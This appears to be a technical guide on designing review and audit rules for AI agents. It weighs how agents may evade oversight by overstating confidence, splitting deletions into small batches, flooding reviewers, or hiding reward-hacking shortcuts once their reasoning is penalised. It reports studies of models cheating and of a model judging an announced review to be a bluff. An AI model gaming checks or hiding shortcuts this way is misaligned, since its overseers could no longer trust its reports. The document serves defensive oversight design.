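During training, a penalty lowers the reward, and the training process then adjusts the model to make the penalised behaviour less likely. This can work even if the model never anticipates the penalty. Once a model is in use, its parameters usually stay fixed from one step to the next, so a penalty can deter the model only if it expects the penalty and acts to avoid it.

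Ending the task might be such a penalty. Suppose an agent behaves as if finishing were worth 9, and the company stops the task whenever an audit finds a violation. The 10% threshold then applies. But if the agent has only a 10% chance of finishing honestly, it has only 0.9 to lose, and the company would have to audit 53% of steps. The penalty is therefore weakest when the agent is already failing, which may be when it is most likely to take a shortcut.

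Some models reason about whether anyone will notice a violation. In an example from OpenAI, a model told not to write code considered doing so anyway, noted that the people checking would see the code run, and decided to obey. A model in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* read a warning about possible manual review and reasoned that it might be a bluff, because there was too much data for people to read. An announced audit won't deter a model that reaches that conclusion.

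Telling a model that its behaviour is being observed can have a large effect or almost none. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that invited cheating, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The line mentioned no penalty, and peralice describes the work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative. A company that wants to rely on deterrence would have to test whether it works on its own model.

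Penalties work more normally on the people around the agent than on the agent itself. An employee who mislabels deletions can lose the right to approve them, and a supplier can lose a contract. Anonymous outsiders have little to lose, so in their case the company should count only the damage that audits prevent directly.

### Understated stakes and uncertainty

Models can be overconfident even when they gain nothing from it, but an agent that benefits from skipping review also has an incentive to overstate its confidence. Rewarding accurate confidence does little to prevent this when confidence is close to 100%. Under the Brier score, an agent that is right with probability p but states s adds (s − p)² to its average penalty. An agent that states 99% when its true chance of being right is 97% adds only 0.0004. If statements of at least 99% avoid review, that agent benefits from overstating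 whenever avoiding review is worth more than 0.0004 to it.

The agent's account of its work can also be wrong. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solution using numbers slightly different from those in its code, which hid a material difference in what the code did.

To keep an agent from avoiding review by understating the stakes, the company can get a second estimate from a source that doesn't gain from skipping review. A program can look up whether a table has a backup, and a separate model can grade the stakes from the command itself, without reading the agent's argument for it. The company can then send disagreements to a reviewer and audit some of the steps that both estimates rate as safe. This adds work even when the agent isn't gaming the rule. If the two estimates differ on 5% of 1,000 steps for innocent reasons, reviewing those steps at $2 each costs $100. The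 separate model may also miss the same risks as the agent.

Users can have an incentive to overstate the stakes of a request if high stakes bring faster service or more computation. When every request is labeled "urgent", the label no longer helps the reviewer choose among them. The company can limit how many urgent requests each team may make, but this may delay a team that has more urgent requests than usual one week.

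### Splitting a large action into small ones

When only large actions are reviewed, people have a reason to split them into smaller ones. In the United States, banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the government, and some customers avoided the reports by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits. This is known as structuring, and it has been a federal crime since 1986, even if the money is legal. Banks must also add up the cash deposits they know a customer has made on the same day.

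Suppose a company reviews any permanent deletion of more than 100 rows. A user could get around the rule by deleting 1,000 rows in small batches, and an agent might do the same innocently because small batches are easier to manage. A *cumulative limit* covers both cases by adding up the expected loss from unreviewed steps. At an expected loss of $5 per row, a daily limit of $500 allows 100 rows to be permanently deleted without review each day, regardless of batch size.

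Honest work also uses up the limit, so an agent that makes 150 unrelated deletions in a day would have to stop for a review after the first 100. A daily limit misses someone who spreads the deletions over a month, while a monthly one holds up more ordinary work. The company has to count deletions by table as well as by user, in case several accounts share the job. Structuring law can also catch honest people. A shop may bank just under $10,000 at a time for ordinary reasons, such as an insurance policy that covers no more cash than that. The US tax authority seized money from businesses like these, then announced in 2014 that it would generally stop doing so when the money came from a legal source.

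Splitting a violation into smaller steps gives an audit more chances to find something, so it helps the agent only if small steps escape scrutiny. In von Stengel's model, a large violation can consist of several smaller ones, as when someone diverts nuclear material a little at a time until there is enough for a bomb. With one audit over ten steps, an agent that commits a violation in one step can expect to gain 0.47. If it has to take three steps, each worth a third as much, its expected gain falls to 0.42. If the three steps are worthless until all are complete, it falls to 0.37.

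Random audits of small steps work well alongside a cumulative limit, as long as the auditor can recognize when a step is part of a violation. Each step may look harmless alone, so the auditor needs to read the history of the task, which takes longer than reading the step alone.

### Filling the reviewer's queue

A reviewer who tires with each decision is more likely to let a harmful request through after a stream of routine ones. This can happen without malice, for example when a badly configured agent asks permission for every file it opens.

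A company can keep one team from using up a reviewer's time by limiting each team's share. Suppose five teams share a reviewer who has 60 minutes a day, and each team gets 12 minutes. A team that submits 200 file edits then delays only its own work. Fixed limits can waste time on days when one team needs 20 minutes and another needs none, but the company can release unused time in the afternoon.

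If a request goes ahead automatically after an hour without an answer, people can avoid review by filling the queue. Making every request wait for an answer removes that incentive but also delays honest users. The company can reduce these delays by letting recoverable steps go ahead and holding only those that nobody could undo.

### Inputs that waste or withhold computation

Agents read emails, web pages and documents written by people outside the company, and this text can change how much an agent thinks. Gema and colleagues found that irrelevant material can make a model reason for longer and less accurately, while Rodionov and colleagues found that it can cut a model's reasoning short. Those researchers added the text themselves to study its effects, but an outsider could do the same to run up the company's bill or reduce scrutiny of a particular step.

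A cap on the computation for each request limits the waste. It also cuts off some difficult but legitimate requests, which the agent then has to pass to a person or leave undone.

To guard against withheld computation, the company should set a minimum level of checking based on what the command can do, not on how the surrounding text describes it. For the customer records, the agent could run the $1 check on every permanent deletion, including the 900 clear rows it would otherwise skip. The check is worth only 40 cents on a clear row, so the company loses $540 by checking them all if every error is accidental. But if an outsider would otherwise have slipped even one wrong deletion into those rows, the extra checks pay off, because a 90% catch rate saves an average of $900 on that deletion.

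### When training changes the signal

An allocation rule can fail without anyone trying to defeat it if training changes the signals it depends on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) sets out Google's approach to the safety of its new model. Google also described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) to a model's written reasoning.

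Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. Google measured open discussion by counting hacking-related terms. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

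Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a given number of solutions at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs suggest, it would have taken 126 in the same number of solutions by the end and not mentioned 46. Someone who counted hacking-related terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though shortcuts had become more common and unmentioned ones had roughly quadrupled.

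In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused mentions to fall in the main run, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts themselves, which ordinary training might have produced anyway. Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

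The same thing could happen to any signal the allocation rule uses. Training can lower a warning signal by making the agent safer or by breaking the link between the signal and the danger. A reward that depends only on the signal reinforces both changes equally.

| Signal | Training pressure | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Penalty for asking a person | High confidence on doubtful steps |
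| Agreement among proposals | Reward for consistency | The same mistake in every proposal |
| Flags from a check | Penalty for flagged steps | Mistakes that the check can't recognize |
| Written reasoning | Penalty for mentioning shortcuts | Shortcuts without any mention |

Only the last row describes a measured result. The others follow from the same reasoning, and a designer would have to test for them.

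A designer can also apply this pressure without training a model. If the designer tries twenty versions of the agent's instructions and keeps the one with the fewest flags, this favours instructions that lead to fewer mistakes, but also instructions that lead to mistakes the check misses. The designer can guard against this by keeping at least one check out of both training and selection, and comparing its results with those of the regular check.

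A company that keeps a signal out of training gives up an easy source of feedback. When it finds worrying reasoning, it can't train the model to stop writing it. It has to find out why the model is taking shortcuts, which may mean fixing the tasks that reward them. Google's stated policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Telling strategy from habit

An agent games a rule strategically if it chooses to break it because it expects to escape review, and would comply if it expected an audit. A trained habit can have the same effect without any such choice. The model in Google's run may never have reasoned about hiding anything. The penalty could have favoured solutions that lacked certain words until the model left those words out by default.

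How much to audit depends on whether the agent breaks the rule strategically or out of habit. Suppose 1% of its steps are violations that cost $1,000 each. If the agent is strategic and the earlier payoffs apply, announcing an 11% audit rate stops all of them. If the violations come from habit, the same audits catch about one in nine, and the rest do $8,900 of damage per 1,000 steps. The company should then audit every step, at $2 each or $2,000 per 1,000 steps, because each audit saves an average of $10. If habit caused violations in fewer than 0.2% of steps, an audit would cost more than it saves.

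A company can test whether a model's cheating is strategic by changing only the announced audit rate. On peralice's figures, Fable 5.1's cheating looks more like a habit, since it hardly changed when the prompt mentioned measurement. But Fable 5.1 might also have missed the significance of that line, or might not have expected any consequences. Fable 5.2's improvement might have come from reasoning about being observed, or from training that taught it to behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test.

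Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks. In peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%. The benchmark's tasks offer unusually obvious chances to cheat, so the rates should be lower in ordinary work.

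It is unclear how far cheating spreads to other behaviour. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in training also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Their models learned to cheat reliably, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and runs. A company that finds its agent mislabelling deletions should therefore check the agent's other reports, but not assume they are false too.

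An audit helps most against a habit by finding its cause. Once auditors catch the habit, the company can look for the part of training that rewarded it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the agent learned to call deletions recoverable because tasks with that label finished sooner and earned more reward, the company can stop rewarding the time saved by skipping review. If the company instead trains the agent to avoid whatever the auditors catch, it puts the audit under the same pressure as the reasoning in Google's run.

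## Testing whether the rule works

### What to measure

An allocation rule can reduce the number of mistakes and still leave a company worse off. Suppose one rule lets through 5 mistakes in 1,000 steps, all of them permanent deletions that cost $1,000 each. Another lets through 10 mistakes, which cost $20 each to reverse, and uses $500 more of reviewers' time. The first rule is more accurate, at 99.5% against 99.0%, but its mistakes cost $5,000, while the second rule's mistakes and extra review cost $700 in total.

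A designer should compare rules by their total expected loss, which includes delay, computation, reviewers' time, the harm from mistakes and the value lost when a rule blocks good steps. The designer should set the weight of each loss before seeing any results, to avoid choosing weights that favour a particular rule.

Good steps that get blocked are easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) counts them by checking whether an ordinary method correctly answered the questions that a cautious method declined. A company can do the same by recording what the agent proposed before each review.

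### Choosing an operating point

Many rules accept steps above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person. *Coverage* is the share of steps the rule accepts without review, and *risk* is the error rate among those steps. A lower threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a *risk-coverage curve*, and each point on it is an *operating point* the company could choose.

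*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports such a curve for a model's answers to 1,218 test prompts. The costs in the table assume that a review costs $2 and always corrects an error.

| | Accept all | Accept the most confident 80% | Accept the most confident 35% | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 1,218 | 975 | 427 | 0 |
| Errors among them | 89 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
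| Error rate among them | 7.3% | 2.6% | 0% | – |
| Total cost if an error costs $5 | $445 | $611 | $1,582 | $2,436 |
| Total cost if an error costs $20 | $1,780 | $986 | $1,582 | $2,436 |
| Total cost if an error costs $100 | $8,900 | $2,986 | $1,582 | $2,436 |

The best operating point depends on the cost of an error. Of these four, accepting everything is cheapest if an error costs less than about $7.60. Accepting 80% is cheapest from there to about $44, and accepting 35% is cheapest above that.

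Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 72.8%. The researchers looked for a threshold at which agent and reviewers together would reliably be right at least 76% of the time. To reach that target, reviewers had to see 29.6% of cases with Sonnet 5 and 39.2% with GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did.

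Nobody carried out these reviews. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. They calculated that this figure could fall to 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4 before the rules missed the target. A company should measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on either rule.

### Testing the threshold on new cases

A threshold that looks best on one set of cases often does worse on the next, because some of its success was luck. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose each threshold on half of their cases, froze it and tested it on the other half. A rule passed only if the lower limit of its 95% confidence interval reached the target. When they chose thresholds that just met the target on the first half, 46% of the rules passed. When they required thresholds to beat the target by five percentage points on the first half, 95% passed. One agent,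 GLM-5.2, scored 76.2% on the second half but failed because its lower limit, 72.5%, was below the target.

Li and colleagues found a similar benefit from caution when they used the fast judge JEV for confident verdicts and passed the rest to GPT-6 Astra. When they chose the threshold from about 100 labelled examples, using a lower confidence limit instead of the best estimate cut the chance of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. On 570 new pairs of answers from two new kinds of work, the procedure matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly and saved a quarter of the fee.

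Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, correct for this. Experts judge the answers each candidate rule would release, and an exact test determines whether the results are good enough to approve it. If a rule's true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 59 answers. If a company tries ten thresholds and divides the 5% risk of passing a bad rule by luck equally among them, each threshold needs 104 answers without an error.

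Cho and Sun tested their method on questions about financial reports. As the experts judged more answers, the share that the rule could release without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released answers after consistently high scores from an automated check, either exceeded the 5% error limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

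### Comparing the rule with simpler ones

The designer should compare the rule with giving every step the same effort, assigning effort at random, and giving every step the maximum. The first two should use the same total effort as the rule. The third uses more, so the designer should compare its total loss with the rule's, counting effort as part of the loss.

The earlier comparison of $1 checks on the 1,000 permanent deletions left out random checks, which the table adds.

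| Rule | Spent on checks | Value after that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $8,091 |
| Check 100 rows at random | $100 | $8,077 |
| Check the 100 doubtful rows | $100 | $8,492 |
| Check every row | $1,000 | $7,952 |

Checking rows at random loses money here, so the whole gain comes from choosing the right rows. The same $100 would pay for a ten-cent check on every row, but that check would need to be worth 58% as much as the $1 check to match the rule.

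How much a rule improves on fixed effort can depend on the budget and the task. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) compares a learned rule with fixed effort under the same budget limits. At the largest of three budgets, the learned rule raised accuracy on difficult mathematics by 5.2 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the model. On easier problems, where accuracy was already 94.6%, it added 1.9 points. Over a wider range of budgets, the largest relative gains came at middle-sized budgets, so a designer should test the rule at more than one budget.

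Some rules, such as a model trained to decline certain questions, have only one operating point. To test one against a rule with an adjustable threshold, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) sets the threshold so that both rules answer the same share of questions, then compares their error rates.

The rule's budget must include the effort spent producing its signals. Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, used agreement among four attempts to decide which mathematics problems deserved more reasoning. They scored each method by its average accuracy as it used up the budget. For a small DeepSeek model, the agreement method scored 0.819 before they counted the three extra attempts and 0.672 afterwards. Dividing effort evenly among the problems scored 0.813.

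### Measuring what extra effort changes

Comparing steps that got longer reasoning with steps that got less can be a misleading test of whether longer reasoning helps, because hard steps get more of it. Suppose an agent reasons briefly about 800 easy steps and gets 1% wrong, and reasons at length about 200 hard steps and gets 10% wrong. If it would have got 20% of the hard steps wrong with brief reasoning, longer reasoning halved their error rate, even though that rate is still ten times the rate for the easy steps.

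Running the same step twice from the same starting point, as PORA did in training, avoids this problem. Chu and colleagues paused two small models every 256 tokens during mathematics problems. At each pause, they had the model answer immediately and also had it reason for another 256 tokens before answering. They repeated the longer run four times from the same point.

| | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
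|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that more reasoning corrected | 26.6% | 18.9% |
| Right answers that more reasoning spoiled | 1.4% | 1.9% |

If these rates were the same for every problem, more reasoning would lower Qwen3's accuracy whenever its current answer had less than a 5% chance of being wrong. For DeepSeek, the limit would be about 9%. Below these limits, it would be better to stop reasoning even if tokens were free.

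Chu and colleagues also tested whether rules could predict which errors more reasoning would correct. A simple rule that predicted only whether the current answer was wrong did 1.6% to 1.8% better than dividing effort evenly. Rules that also predicted the effect of further reasoning scored between 0.7% worse and 0.7% better than the simple rule. A designer testing a complicated rule should therefore also compare it with one that predicts only whether the current answer is wrong.

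Rules for reviewing finished work are easier to compare because the designer can apply different thresholds to the same saved results. If a review changes what the agent does next, the designer has to run whole tasks under each rule. Using the same tasks for every rule reduces the effect of chance, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends comparing the results task by task. In live work, the agent can't repeat a step such as sending an email under each rule, but the company can give extra effort to a small random share of steps and compare them with similar steps that didn't get it.

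### Finding errors that nobody reviewed

A company sees the errors its reviewers catch, but it may never learn about errors in steps that nobody reviewed. If it counts only the errors it knows about, a rule that sends fewer steps to reviewers can appear to make the agent safer.

*CARE* (2026) describes a system for inspecting customer-service agents in production. Its main measure is the number of confirmed bad cases divided by all cases, including those that reviewers never saw, so the paper treats the result as a lower bound on the true rate of bad cases.

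Unreviewed cases can contain most of the errors. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an audit of 350 job postings labelled by a model found 62 that the model had missed and 8 that it had wrongly flagged. Someone who checked only flagged postings would have found only the 8. The next round of auditing concentrated on unflagged postings.

Random audits can deter violations, and they also let a company estimate how many errors its reviews miss. Suppose 10,000 steps go ahead without review, and the company audits 200 at random and finds one harmful step. Each audited step represents 50, so the best estimate is 50 harmful steps. But the 95% interval is about 0.013% to 2.75%, or roughly 1 to 275 harmful steps. If each harmful step costs $1,000, the interval for the total loss is about $1,000 to $275,000.

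If reviewers also found 20 harmful steps among the ones the rule sent them, the estimated total is 70. The company has stopped those 20 and the one found in the audit, so about 49 of the 70, or 70%, got through.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of weighting to adjust a threshold while the agent works. People review every decision below the threshold and a random share γ of those above it. An error found in a random audit raises the threshold, so people review more decisions, while an error found in a required review lowers it slightly. Over time, this keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen limit.

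Their guarantee is weak when errors are rare. The share that escapes can differ from the limit by up to

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where n is the expected number of errors and η determines how far the threshold moves each time. If γ is 2%, then 1/γ is 50. With 100 errors, that term alone allows a gap of 50 percentage points, and it takes 5,000 errors to reduce it to one point. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that auditors are always right.

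A company can find failures faster by testing where they are most likely. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), a method that learned from earlier failures found five times as many failures per dollar, weighted by impact, as testing spread evenly across scenarios. It used 2.8% of its 50 trials on scenarios that could not fail, compared with 34.2% for even testing. But failures are overrepresented in a targeted search, so the company still needs a random sample to estimate how common they are.

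### How many clean audits are enough

Finding no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n random audits is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about

3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a company therefore needs about 3,000 audits without a failure. If one audit finds a failure, the company needs about 4,700 audits in total.

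Small audits can't rule out a fairly high error rate. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), agents collect results from published studies. Another agent checked the data taken from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. By the 3/n rule, the data from up to about 10% of papers could still contain such an error, even if the checking agent missed nothing.

The 427 most confident answers in the risk-coverage table contained no errors, but by the same rule their true error rate could be as high as 0.7%. If an error cost $1,000, the expected loss could be $7 an answer, more than the $2 cost of a review. The real upper limit on the error rate is somewhat higher, because the 35% cut-off was picked from the curve after the results were known.

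At $2 each, 3,000 audits cost $6,000. A company that takes only 1,000 steps of a certain kind each year could review all of them for $2,000, so it has little reason to try to prove that they are safe without review.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Auditors also miss some failures. If they catch a share c of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean audits becomes 3 / (c × n). At a catch rate of 80%, a company needs 3,750 clean audits to support a failure rate below 0.1%. At the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured by planting dangerous commands, it needs about 22,000.

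Planting known errors is useful because real ones may be too rare to measure a catch rate. In an example from Jarmak, a natural sample of 100 items contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. Even with 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate of a reviewer who catches 40 is about 66% to 90%.

A test set with many planted errors also makes flags look more reliable than they are in ordinary work. Suppose a reviewer sees 40 bad steps and 40 good ones, catches 36 of the bad steps and wrongly flags two good ones. About 95% of the flags are right. If only 2% of real steps are bad, the same reviewer would correctly flag 18 of every 1,000 steps and wrongly flag 49, so only 27% of the flags would be right. The company has to reweight the results to match its actual mix of good and bad steps.

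Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The company can test this by auditing a random sample of the steps that reviewers approved. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted errors. In real work, they reject 60 bad steps, and an audit of one-tenth of the approved steps finds four more. That suggests they missed about 40 in total, so they catch about 60% of real errors.

Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted errors, or pay more attention because they know they are being tested. The company can base planted errors on real incidents, change them often and insert them at unpredictable times. If reviewers catch familiar types of planted error much more often than new ones, they have probably learned to recognize the familiar ones. The company must also make sure that approving a planted step does no harm, for example by never running the command.

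### Noticing when the rule is out of date

A rule can stop working even if nobody changes it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that passes its tests and runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. The paper recommends writing down important assumptions and monitoring whether they still hold. For the deletions, one such assumption is that the backups work.

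| Sign | Possible cause | What to re-measure |
|---|---|---|
| The share of steps sent to reviewers rises or falls sharply | A new model uses the confidence scale differently, or the work has changed | Error rate at each confidence level |
| Random audits find more failures | A less reliable model or unfamiliar work | Error rate for each type of step |
| The agent uses commands that nobody has graded | New tools | Severity and reversibility |
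| Restoring data fails or takes longer | Changes to backups or permissions | Cost of a mistake |
| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Fatigue, habit or harder requests | Catch rate and workload |
| Extra reasoning rarely changes the action | A more capable model | Effect of reasoning, using paired runs |

An agent can also remain confident while making more mistakes. Li and colleagues found that when JEV was at least 90% confident, it was wrong on 1.5% of pairs in which the better answer was written more elaborately, and on 7.9% of pairs in which the worse answer was. A company that monitored only average confidence could miss such a rise in errors.

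If only the target or the cost of review changes, Chatrath and colleagues recommend recalculating the rule from existing results. If the definition of success changes, the company can rescore saved runs, provided they contain the necessary information. A new model, new tools or a different kind of work requires new runs and a new test.

Old labels may be a poor substitute for new ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) found in simulations that estimates based on 600 earlier labels were off by an average of 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimates based on 4,800 were still off by 0.077. Labelling a random 12% of the new cases and combining those labels with a model's predictions reduced the error to about 0.02.

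Routine audits can take weeks to reveal a rise in an agent's error rate. Suppose a company audits 100 file edits a week, normally finds one error, and investigates if it finds four or more. It will have a false alarm about once a year. If the error rate triples to 3%, the audit has a 35% chance of triggering an investigation in any week, so the company will take nearly three weeks on average to notice. It should therefore retest the rule before it installs a new model or gives the agent a new tool.
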